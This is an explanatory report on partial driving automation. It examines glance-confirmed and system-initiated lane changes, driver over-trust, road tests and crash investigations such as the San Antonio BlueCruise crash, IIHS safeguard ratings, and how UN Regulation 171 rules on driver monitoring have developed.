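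George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Their participants were aged 23 to 36, had no pedals to operate and had been told that the automation might fail. Drivers who reacted later also tended to report a stronger sense of control, so feeling in control may be a poor guide to how well a driver supervises the automation.

Just holding the wheel may not bring the same benefit. On Volvo's test track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't make them steer sooner. With shared control, drivers could feel through the wheel where the car was about to steer and correct it without switching off the automation.

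### Changing lanes with a glance

BMW has tried to combine the driver's instruction with a mirror check by letting drivers confirm a proposed lane change with a look at the exterior mirror. DeMattia (2024) reports in *BMW’s Eye-Activated Lane Changing Might Finally Put Those Turn Signals to Use* that the look turns on the indicator and the car then steers into the other lane. According to IoT World Today's *BMW Develops Eye-Activated Self-Driving Tech*, the same camera reads the glance and monitors whether the driver is alert. Drivers can still confirm with the indicator instead.

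The feature is spreading. In October 2025, BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* announced that the iX3, an electric SUV, had been approved under UN Regulation No 171. When route guidance is on, the car also proposes lane changes at motorway junctions and exits, which the driver confirms with a glance. Tholund, in *BMW Highway Assistant*, reports that customers have driven more than 200 million kilometres hands-free and that the system is expanding from one European country to over 20. The distance shows that people use the system, but it doesn't measure how well they check before changing lanes.

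*GM Wants Its Cars To Change Lanes for You* (Hurd, 2026) describes GM's patent application for a similar idea, in which a camera works out from the driver's eye movements when and where they want to go. The driver would both request and confirm the lane change by looking. Hurd struggles to see the point, because Super Cruise already overtakes slower traffic by itself. One advantage is that the car would have some evidence that the driver had looked. A patent application doesn't mean that GM will sell the feature.

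Approving a lane change with a glance has a clear advantage over doing it with a button. The 11 drivers who approved an overtake without checking the mirror could not have done so with BMW's system unless they had used the indicator. But a glance that triggers a lane change is a useful check only if it is long enough for the driver to notice a vehicle and judge its speed, and if the driver is then free to decide against moving.

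Normally a driver looks, decides and then changes lanes. With BMW's glance confirmation, looking in the mirror gives consent to the lane change before the driver has finished judging the traffic. A driver who looks and sees a fast car approaching has already consented, and must rely on the car to wait or cancel the change in the few seconds before it crosses the line. Yet BMW tells owners of the 2023 X7 that its lane change assistant can't replace their own judgment of the traffic.

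DeMattia foresees accidental lane changes for this reason, because drivers who receive a proposal will naturally look in the mirror before deciding. Ordinary scanning could have the same effect. Suppose that a driver looks at the left mirror once every 30 seconds on average, at random moments, and that a proposal stays open for ten seconds. The chance of at least one routine glance in that time is:

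**1 − e^(−10/30) = 28%**

Requiring a longer look would reduce accidental confirmations, but at 130 km/h the car travels 36 metres for every extra second the driver looks away from the road ahead. Drivers who don't want to change lanes might also learn to avoid the mirror while a proposal is open, and so supervise the car less well. A system that asks only for a mirror glance also gives drivers no reason to look over their shoulder.

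Where drivers look reveals something about what they intend. Illgner and colleagues tested this with 124 BMW employees in a simulated Level 2 car, mostly at roundabouts, junctions and traffic lights. Some drivers confirmed each manoeuvre with the accelerator or a button. For others, the car went ahead once they had looked in the required directions and the way seemed clear. The researchers tracked the eyes of 54 participants, who shifted their gaze towards the path ahead when they wanted to proceed and looked towards the possible hazard when the car tried to go and they didn't want it to.

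When changing lanes, drivers look for hazards in the mirror. If the same pattern holds on motorways, a glance at the mirror alone is a poor sign that the driver consents to the lane change, because a worried driver would look there too. A glance at the mirror followed by one into the new lane would be a stronger sign, although Illgner and colleagues did not test lane changes.

Illgner and colleagues also programmed the glance-based car to start two lane changes when the way was not clear, after the driver had made the required glances. The driver then had to brake. In potentially hazardous situations, drivers braked more often if doing so didn't switch the system off, and this helped most with the glance-based version. BMW's iX3 lets drivers brake and steer lightly without switching the system off, so they can more easily cancel a lane change they approved by looking.

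Another solution is to separate the mirror check from the command to change lanes. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a driver-monitoring system from the supplier Mobileye that could ask an inattentive driver to glance at the side mirrors before a lane change. If the driver also had to signal to start the lane change, they could check the mirror, see a motorcycle and decide not to signal.

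## How often do these lane changes go wrong, and has over-trust caused crashes?

No reliable figure exists for how often cars with partial driving automation make a bad lane change in ordinary traffic. In staged motorway tests, some systems pulled out with less room than the UN rules require, though the driver behind usually had to slow only a little. NTSB (2026) concluded that over-reliance on Ford's BlueCruise contributed to two fatal collisions in 2024, but neither car was changing lanes.

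### Five cars on a Tennessee motorway

The most detailed test comes from Vanderbilt University and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) drove six cars for a week in normal traffic on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. On that stretch, five of the cars could make "assisted lane changes", the paper's term for changes that the car steers. All five made driver-initiated changes, one also made driver-confirmed changes, and another also made system-initiated ones.

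The researchers identified 692 lane changes, including manual ones. Each system moved sideways in almost the same way every time, and four of the five did so more gently than human drivers. The fifth finished in about 5 seconds, while the others took 7 or more. Drivers can quickly get used to this regular movement, but they can't judge from it whether the gap is safe.

To test the gaps, the team had one of its cars change lanes while another drove close by in the target lane. Together with similar situations from the rest of the week, this gave 161 lane changes, including manual ones, with one of the team's cars less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Three systems, labelled A, B and C, provided enough data to analyse.

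The human drivers and all three systems sometimes changed lanes with less room than UN Regulation No 171 requires, though the regulation doesn't apply to cars in the United States. Mattas and colleagues used the regulation's longer reaction time throughout, 1.4 seconds instead of 0.4. If the car behind is 20 km/h faster, the extra second adds 5.6 metres to the required gap, which could explain small shortfalls but not large ones.

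The team then simulated how an attentive driver behind would have had to respond, and measured how hard the real driver braked. One lane change by car A stood out on both measures, and the following driver braked at more than 3 m/s². People in the cars said at the time that it was unsafe, and the team didn't try to repeat it. Mattas and colleagues expect that owners encounter such cut-ins too, because the system behaves consistently. That is plausible, but one event in a test that deliberately put a car in the way isn't enough to estimate how often owners encounter them.

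Milder braking was common, even behind car C, the most cautious of the three. In dense traffic, each driver further back may brake a little harder than the one ahead, so a small slowdown can grow into a wave of braking.

All this happens behind the car, so if the other driver brakes in time, the supervising driver may notice nothing and count the lane change as a success. Drivers may therefore learn to trust a system partly from lane changes that went smoothly only because someone else braked.

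### An approved car on a French motorway

European cars must keep a minimum gap, and a second team from the Joint Research Centre checked whether one of them did. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (Cellina, Kriston and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 test of a car approved under UN Regulation No 79, carried out on the A31 between Dijon and Nancy. The driver ordered lane changes while another of the team's cars approached in the next lane, measuring the distance with a lidar. A third car followed the test car to keep other traffic away and mark when the driver should signal.

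The car completed 18 of the 27 lane changes and called off the other nine. In six of the 18, the approaching car was closer than the regulation allows when the test car crossed the line. In three of those six, the gap was still clearly too small after the researchers allowed for measurement error. They knew the moment of crossing only to the nearest second, but this matters little when the speeds are similar, because a car that is 5 km/h faster gains only 1.4 metres in a second.

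All six cases involved small speed differences. When two cars travel at the same speed, the formula's minimum gap is the distance they cover in one second, or 31 metres at 110 km/h. A car that pulls in 20 metres ahead leaves a gap of about 0.65 seconds. Nobody has to brake immediately, which fits the testers' report that none of the six felt dangerous. But the driver behind has less time to react if the car in front then brakes hard.

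Regulation 79 requires only one approval test in which the system must call off a lane change because of an approaching vehicle, and that test takes place on a proving ground with the car travelling at less than 100 km/h. All six shortfalls occurred in conditions the test doesn't cover. Cellina and colleagues tested one car and deliberately chose distances near the limit, so the shortfalls in a third of completed changes don't show how often this happens in everyday driving. But drivers can't assume that an approved car will never move into a gap that is too small.

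### What short tests and dashboards miss

Magazine road tests can reveal differences between systems, but they are too short to measure rare errors. In *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*, McNamara (November 2026) tested seven cars on a 37-mile British route that included motorway and other roads. A driver who leaves the motorway on such a route has to notice that the car may now be able to do less.

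Guy Mangiamele, whose firm AMCI Testing evaluates new cars, gives a rough idea of how rare the errors may be. Speaking about Tesla's system, he said that it might take 500 or 1,000 miles but that "at some point it's going to get something wrong", according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. If a car makes one serious error every 500 miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one in 37 miles is:

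**1 − e^(−37/500) = 7%**

Even if all seven cars were that error-prone, there would be a 60% chance that none of them made such an error on the route.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined whether lane keeping systems warn drivers when they can't detect lane markings properly. It covered 13 models from Toyota and Lexus, Hyundai and Honda, all of which have a display that shows whether the car detects the markings. Using 39,800 seconds of driving, the researchers compared this display with a separate windscreen camera's confidence level for the markings and with how hard the driver steered.

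None of the three signals is always right, and the researchers had no independent record of when the markings were hard to see. They used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each signal is from how often the three agree. By this estimate, the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to see (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%), while the separate camera detected 80%.

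The car's display never showed a problem in half of the episodes when the separate camera's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more. Honda's display missed 10% of these episodes, compared with 50% for Toyota's and 54% for Hyundai's, so the higher miss rates are avoidable with current technology.

The display sometimes showed the lane as visible when the car's camera was unsure of the markings. This mattered most when the driver was also leaving the steering to the car, a combination that occurred for about 48 seconds per hour of driving. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in its lane shifted by more than half a metre in 46% of cases, compared with 6% when the display and camera both indicated that the lane was visible. Part of that difference may be measurement error, because the position readings came from the same camera. Yang and colleagues also used recordings chosen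 because lane keeping was difficult, and only 11% of those 48 seconds per hour were on motorways.

The study excluded every second in which a lane change was under way, and it didn't test Super Cruise, BlueCruise or Tesla's system. It is still relevant to lane changes because those systems also depend on lane markings. Super Cruise prompts the driver to take over if it loses the markings halfway across, but only if it detects the loss. A normal-looking display is therefore weak evidence that the car has correctly located the next lane.

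### Why crash counts mislead

News reports often count the crashes that happened with a driver-assistance system on. Such a count can't show whether the system makes driving more dangerous, because it leaves out how far people drove with the system on. Ford has put BlueCruise in more than a million vehicles, so some crashes would happen with it on even if it had no effect on safety.

Crash rates per mile with and without automation can be compared fairly only if the miles were driven on similar roads. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads, and that automation makes no difference. Owners who use it only on motorways will crash once per million miles with it on. If they split their manual miles equally between the two kinds of road, they will crash twice per million miles with it off, so the system will appear to halve the crash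 rate.

Reporting rules distort the counts further. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving these systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the other after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars sent the company data about BlueCruise, but no direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off.

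Manufacturers learn about incidents in different ways, and the NTSB found discrepancies in how many they report. A company whose cars automatically send it a report of every crash can therefore look worse than one that relies on customers to report them.

Even when a crash is reported to the regulator, there may be little information about the driver. No federal rule requires cars to record what partial automation was doing before a crash, so investigators may know only that the system was on. In one of the BlueCruise crashes, the module that should have saved pictures of the road and sensor data saved nothing, perhaps because it lost power.

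### What insurance claims show

Comparing groups of cars avoids some of these problems, because researchers don't need to know about each driver. IIHS (2024) summarised two such comparisons of the same Nissan and BMW models. The Highway Loss Data Institute, its partner organisation, used claims from insurers covering 85% of private cars in the United States. IIHS's Jessica Cicchino then used police crash records from 17 states.

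The claims data showed benefits from features that intervene in an emergency, but no further benefit from partial automation. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. BMWs that had adaptive cruise control as well as the emergency features had 25% fewer such claims, and partial automation again brought no significant further reduction.

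These data couldn't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was using, so thousands of car-park scrapes could have hidden a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore looked only at the kinds of crashes that partial automation might prevent, and separated those on motorways from those on other roads.

Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer front-to-rear crashes, but the system may not be the reason. They had 62% fewer than Rogues without any crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for Rogues that had everything except the automatic steering. The apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. For BMW, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on slow or fast roads.

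IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". This reasonably summarizes the benefits found, but unlike power windows, partial automation can tempt drivers to stop watching the road. The studies also don't show that the systems cause crashes. The systems could slightly reduce crashes when drivers are attentive and slightly increase them when they aren't, leaving no overall effect.

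These studies didn't examine lane-change features. The cars in them were between five and 11 years old in 2024, and IIHS acknowledged that newer systems may be safer. No later claims study appears to cover the hands-free systems, and researchers doing one would still need manufacturers to disclose when their systems were on.

### What federal investigators have examined

NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. According to its *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the agency moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, called an engineering analysis, in January 2025, covering about 129,000 Mustang Mach-E electric SUVs. By then it had reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving these and comparable Ford vehicles. Many owners complained that they had to brake hard because adaptive cruise control hadn't slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle.

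NHTSA's investigation is mainly about what the car fails to detect, but the agency also wants to know how well drivers can respond when the system reaches its limits. NHTSA identified four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, two of them fatal. The investigation was still under way in June 2025, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) asked Ford for more details.

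Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 after an investigation into whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA began to examine whether safety problems remained after the recall, CBT News reported. Neither the recall nor the NHTSA review was specifically about lane changes.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 9 October 2025, covering 2.88 million Teslas, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). The agency was reviewing 58 reports of cars breaking traffic law, including by running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports included 14 crashes, in which 23 people were injured. At least six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered a junction on a red light. These are allegations about what the car did, and they don't establish whether its driver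 was watching.

An earlier investigation, opened in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, covers about 2.4 million Teslas. Opening an investigation doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect. In July 2026 the agency closed an investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

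The best-known court verdict concerns a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla with Autopilot on ran through a junction and killed a woman standing by a parked car. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver, whom the jury held mainly responsible, had been reaching for a dropped phone. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the car's speed control. He was clearly inattentive, but the crash didn't involve a lane change. The jury divided legal responsibility, so its percentages don't measure how much over-trust contributed.

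### The last half minute in San Antonio

The NTSB's investigation of the first BlueCruise crash shows second by second what the driver was doing. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Mustang Mach-E home to Houston and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10, where the speed limit was 70 mph.

| Time before impact | What happened |
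|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The Ford sounded a chime and displayed a message telling the driver to look at the road |
| 5 to 15 seconds, by her own estimate | A driver ahead, steering by hand, changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda |
| 8 seconds | The Ford gave the driver the same alert again |
| Last 5 seconds | The driver looked mostly at the central screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and glanced at the road three times |
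| 0.2 seconds | The driver's last glance at the road began |
| Impact | The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered away |

The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Each alert came only after the driver had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. During the last five seconds the car covered 167 metres, and he watched the road for at most 0.4 seconds of that time, or 13 metres. The system classified him as attentive throughout and gave no further alert, because even a 0.2-second look at the road restarted its five-second count.

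The car also had a limit he may not have known about. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at high speed, to avoid braking for signs and bridges by mistake. The threshold is 65 mph according to NTSB and 62 mph according to NHTSA. The owner's manual warned that cruise control wasn't a collision avoidance system but didn't specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but didn't detect the Honda as a hazard.

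NTSB attributed the crash to the driver being distracted, probably by the navigation display, because of over-reliance on the automation. It said the car's failure to detect the Honda contributed, as did the place where the Honda had stopped, possibly because its driver was drunk. The Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit. KVIA reported that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is consistent with NTSB's finding, because missing a stopped car at that speed was a limit of the design rather than a breakdown.

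### Did over-trust cause the crashes?

To show that over-trust caused a crash, investigators need evidence that the driver stopped watching or held back from acting because they expected too much of the system. They also have to show that a more sceptical driver would probably have avoided the crash.

Among the federal cases, the San Antonio crash comes closest to showing that over-trust caused a crash. The recordings prove that the driver wasn't watching the road, and the driver ahead of him was able to avoid the Honda by watching. It is less certain how much the driver who crashed trusted his car. He declined an NTSB interview and told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. NTSB's inference that he trusted the automation too much is still reasonable, because he kept looking back at the screen at 75 mph after two warnings, which few people would risk while steering by hand. But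 drivers without any automation also hit stopped vehicles while looking at a screen, so nobody can be sure that he would have looked up in an ordinary car.

The second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, is harder to attribute. A 23-year-old driver hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. The NTSB cited over-reliance on the automation, but also alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and probable phone use. The impairment or the phone use could have caused the crash without BlueCruise. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case had no trial date, according to Newsday.

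In other cases, the public evidence shows little more than that a system was on, or that the driver believed it was. After a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident, the driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026), but his statement doesn't show whether he or the system was controlling the car. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

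Over-trust can also contribute to a crash when the system is off. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's system for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. According to Carscoops, he said he had wrongly assumed it was on when he bent down to pick up his phone. He said of using Autopilot at 20 mph, "I honestly have zero worries." His account is unusually direct evidence of what a driver expected, but a count of crashes with the system on would leave out this crash.

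The best evidence that over-trust can cause a collision comes from Volvo's test track, where drivers saw an obstacle ahead and waited for the car to brake. The researchers knew what the car would do and could ask every driver what they had expected. The road cases suggest that something similar happens in traffic, but they don't show how often.

In a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The Italian brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey. The responses are professional opinions, which may be based partly on the same few well-publicised crashes.

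### Crashes during lane changes

None of these sources isolates crashes caused by a lane-change feature. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes involved version 1.0 of the software, before Ford added hands-free lane changes in version 1.2. The Full Self-Driving investigation includes lane changes into oncoming traffic, but that is a different failure from not detecting a car in the next lane.

Better crash records may still not show which crashes involved automated lane changes. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require cars to record when partial automation was on, what alerts it gave and whether it had a fault. The recommendation doesn't specifically mention recording whether the car was changing lanes, or whether the driver or the system started the change.

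Gaze records could mislead investigators. The Ford system in the San Antonio crash counts only a look through the windscreen as attention to the road. If a car pulled out into the path of a motorcycle, a driver who had stared straight ahead would appear more attentive than one who had checked the mirror.

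## Which safeguards keep drivers watching, and can they tell whether a driver checked the next lane?

Cars with partial driving automation can detect whether the driver is touching the wheel and roughly where the driver is looking. Most rules and tests for these safeguards don't cover whether the driver checked the next lane. The clearest exception is a set of UN amendments that became binding in September 2025. The draft amendments allowed some lane changes only if the driver had looked in an appropriate direction.

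### From a glance away to a full stop

Cars monitor drivers with sensors in the steering wheel, a camera, or both. Some wheel sensors measure torque, the small twisting force that a driver's hands apply. They can miss a lightly resting hand, which may be why drivers in the month-long Tesla trial often got reminders even with a hand on the wheel. Capacitive sensors detect touch, as a phone screen does. Neither kind detects where the driver is looking.

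To tell where a driver is looking, the car needs a camera facing the driver. Software finds the driver's face and estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing. Head direction alone is a rough guide, because people can look down at a phone or up at the rearview mirror while barely moving their head. UNECE therefore requires systems to track the eyes (UN Regulation No 171). Systems may use head direction instead when they can't determine the gaze, or when head direction shows sooner that the driver has looked away.

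The software then checks whether the driver is looking at an area that matters for driving. Under the regulation, each manufacturer lists these areas and specifies when each one is relevant. The regulation's original text excludes the dashboard. A timer starts when the driver is no longer looking at any relevant area.

| What the car does | Latest time under Regulation 171 | Distance covered by then at 110 km/h | Latest time in IIHS's 2024 ratings |
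|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a first alert | 5 s | 153 m | 10 s, with two kinds of signal, such as a sound and a message |
| Gives a stronger alert | 8 s | 244 m | 20 s, with a third kind of signal or the start of an emergency slowdown |
| Orders the driver to steer | 13 s | 397 m | No requirement |
| Starts an emergency stop or slowdown | 18 s | 550 m | 35 s |

The UN times apply to a driver who looks away and never looks back, and manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages. On a separate timer, a hands-on system must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds without contact, or after ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road.

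A driver who still hasn't responded may be ill or asleep, so the car stops itself. On a motorway, a car that offers driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane before stopping. Although it is still a Level 2 car, it then changes lanes with nobody supervising.

Drivers who repeatedly ignore alerts are temporarily locked out of the system. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), the draft of the amendments that became binding in 2025, sets the lockout at 30 minutes or more. One emergency stop triggers it, as do two orders to take control or three escalated alerts within half an hour.

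The weak point is that a driver can easily restart the count. Under Regulation 171, a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds may count as renewed attention, as in the San Antonio crash. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, and the draft amendments are more specific. If a driver looked up after an alert but within two seconds looked away again for at least a second, the car would have to give another alert immediately. The San Antonio driver kept looking back at his screen for at least a second at a time, so such a rule might have triggered a third alert if it had applied in the United States.

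### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

All these sensors measure physical signs, so, as UNECE acknowledges, they can't directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task. The camera may record the same thing for two drivers who are looking ahead, even if one is following the traffic and the other is planning dinner.

Indirect signs can help show whether a driver is paying attention. Attentive drivers move their eyes around, so the draft amendments require hands-free systems to give an alert when a driver's gaze hasn't shifted for a significant period. The manufacturer sets this period and explains the choice to the approval authority. Regulation 171 also requires a check on the driver's state, for example for drowsiness, after a long time without any input.

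These measures may catch a driver who is staring blankly or nodding off. They would have done little to help the drivers on Volvo's test track who saw the obstacle but waited for the car to brake, because gaze monitoring can't detect over-trust.

Drivers in the month-long Tesla trial became better at responding to the alerts but did not need fewer of them, so a quick response does not show that a driver has become more attentive.

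### The ratings of March 2024

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 systems from nine manufacturers. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, one system in the GMC Sierra and one in the Nissan Ariya were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor.

These ratings are now mainly of historical interest. They applied only to the models and software that IIHS tested, and the two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall. IIHS expected manufacturers to improve quickly, partly because some fixes needed only a software update.

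The systems differed most in how quickly they reacted. In one test, Teammate gave a sound and a visual alert four seconds after the driver looked away, and it began to slow the car after 16 seconds. Nissan's hands-on system gave two kinds of alert after about six seconds but took about 21 seconds to add a third. Seven systems didn't give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 458 metres in that time.

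None of the 14 systems met every requirement for monitoring the driver. Ford's came very close but didn't detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-facing camera.

Super Cruise was the only system with all the emergency procedures that IIHS wanted: it slowed the car, called for help and prevented the driver from restarting the automation on that drive. It also met all the requirements for attention reminders. But it did not meet IIHS's requirement that the driver start or confirm every lane change. At the time, only Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving changed lanes without any driver input, but Ford has since added system-initiated lane changes to BlueCruise.

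IIHS rated the safeguards but didn't measure whether drivers of better-rated cars watched the road more or crashed less. An earlier alert should help a driver who has looked away, but the ratings don't prove that it does.

### What the UN rules now allow

IIHS discourages system-initiated lane changes, but UNECE has allowed them in stages and set conditions on the driver's attention. The relevant rules are in three versions of Regulation 171.

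| Version | Lane changes the system may initiate | Hands-free driving | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | None | Not covered | In force since September 2024 |
| 01 series of amendments, as drafted | On motorways, with the driver's hands on the wheel | On motorways, up to 130 km/h | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series of amendments | On motorways with hands off, and on other roads with hands on | On motorways | Adopted in June 2026 but not yet binding |

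According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's members later voted 41 to 0 to remove the original text's incomplete references to system-initiated manoeuvres and so reduce the risk of misinterpretation.

The 01 series of amendments added the missing rules. The United Nations notified member countries of the amendments on 26 March 2025, and none of those applying the regulation objected within six months (United Nations, 2025). The amendments then became binding on all the countries applying the regulation. The European Union included Regulation 171 in its vehicle approval law from 1 September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

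The 01 draft let drivers take their hands off the wheel on a motorway, but they then had to order or confirm any lane change. The car could start a lane change itself only while it required the driver's hands on the wheel. It had to give the driver time to refuse, and after a refusal it could not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances changed or a collision was imminent.

Hands-free drivers also get earlier alerts as they go faster. For speeds between 60 and 130 km/h, the draft sets the latest time for the first alert, in seconds, at:

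**5 − 1.5 × (speed in km/h − 60) ÷ 70**

At 110 km/h, this gives 3.9 seconds, during which the car covers 120 metres. At 130 km/h, it gives 3.5 seconds and 126 metres, compared with 181 metres under the ordinary five-second limit.

The 02 series removes the main restriction on system-initiated lane changes. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car may overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must stay on it on all other roads, including city streets.

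A UN committee adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The European Commission says the session ran from 23 to 26 June. If countries again have six months to object after notification, the amendments can't become binding before late December 2026.

Another proposal would also loosen the 01 series. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a May 2026 text that would allow hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, and a barrier or other physical separation from oncoming traffic. Cyclists may use these roads, and manufacturers would have to show that their systems operate safely around them. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent the proposal to a vote in November 2026.

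### The dispute over the amendments

ETSC's *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* reports that the car industry argues a camera would monitor the driver, who would receive a warning and could stop a lane change before it began. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wanted to ensure that cars with these features met the new conditions. Their January 2025 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), described the 01 series as adding the technical requirements needed to make hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres safe.

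Holding the wheel didn't make drivers steer sooner on Volvo's test track, which gives some support for relying less on checks that their hands are on the wheel. A camera can also detect that a driver holding the wheel is reading a message, which a wheel sensor can't.

ETSC objects that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, yet remain fully responsible for what the car does. It argues that "looking towards the road does not guarantee cognitive readiness", so the main safeguard in the new rules doesn't address the main danger. ETSC is right that a camera can't measure whether a driver is mentally ready. But a driver's mind can also wander in manual driving and with hands-on systems, so this limit alone doesn't show that the new features are worse. Its stronger point is that a driver who neither steers nor decides has less reason to keep thinking about the traffic.

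GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes minutes of the January 2026 meeting at which UNECE's working party approved the 02 draft. Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but had reservations about extending hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, which might bring driver assistance (Level 2) too close to automated driving (Level 3). The duty to watch the road may be the only difference a driver notices between the two when the car overtakes by itself and the driver's hands are off the wheel.

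China's representative asked at the same meeting whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before changing the rules again. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each new version added uses for the technology and wasn't meant to correct safety deficiencies in the last one. The working party's chair said the regulation was expected to improve safety and invited delegations to send data.

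The 01 series had been binding for less than four months when the working party approved its successor, so the working party had little time to learn from cars approved under it. The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, but ETSC wants an EU road safety agency to investigate crashes independently. It says Europe is "driving blind" compared with the United States, where manufacturers must report such crashes to NHTSA.

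### Does anything check for a look at the next lane?

Ordinary attention timers are too slow for lane changes. Regulation 171 generally requires a car to signal for three seconds before it starts to cross the line, but even the strictest timer lets a hands-free driver look away for 3.5 seconds before the first alert. A driver who looks down at a phone as the indicator starts could still be looking at it when the tyre reaches the line, without having had an alert.

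The regulation therefore sets extra conditions for manoeuvres. A car must not start one if it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning the driver about disengagement. Under the 01 draft, it also can't start one within seven seconds of telling the driver to look at the road. But a driver who stares straight ahead can meet all these conditions without knowing what is in the next lane.

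The 01 draft also requires the system to have detected that the driver directed their gaze "as appropriate to the proposed manoeuvre" within an appropriate period before it begins. How strictly this applies depends on who starts the lane change.

| Kind of lane change | What the 01 draft requires of the driver's gaze |
|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The system must not detect that the driver is disengaged, but no particular look is necessary |
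| Driver-confirmed | The system must aim not to start without an appropriate look |
| System-initiated | The system must not start without an appropriate look |

UNECE uses "shall aim to" for requirements that a system should generally meet but may not always be able to. The rule for system-initiated lane changes has no such allowance.

For a lane change, an appropriate look would most naturally be at the side mirror or into the next lane, but the draft doesn't mention either or specify how long or how recent the look must be. One manufacturer might require a glance at the correct side mirror in the last three seconds, while another might argue that a look at the rearview mirror is enough. UNECE amended the draft before adopting it, so the binding wording may differ. ETSC describes the monitoring under the 2026 rules as checking that the driver is looking ahead. If approval authorities accept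 that for lane changes, the condition adds almost nothing.

The draft requires the least of drivers who order the lane change themselves, presumably because they are expected to have looked first. The Tesla drivers looked to the side less often, which is a reason to doubt that drivers do look first.

The May 2026 proposal would block a manoeuvre if the driver had been disengaged for more than two seconds. This is easier to test than the existing rule, which gives no minimum time, but it may also be more lenient. The proposal would count a look at the dashboard as attention for up to three seconds, which seems sensible when the car announces lane changes there, although a driver reading the announcement isn't looking at the mirror.

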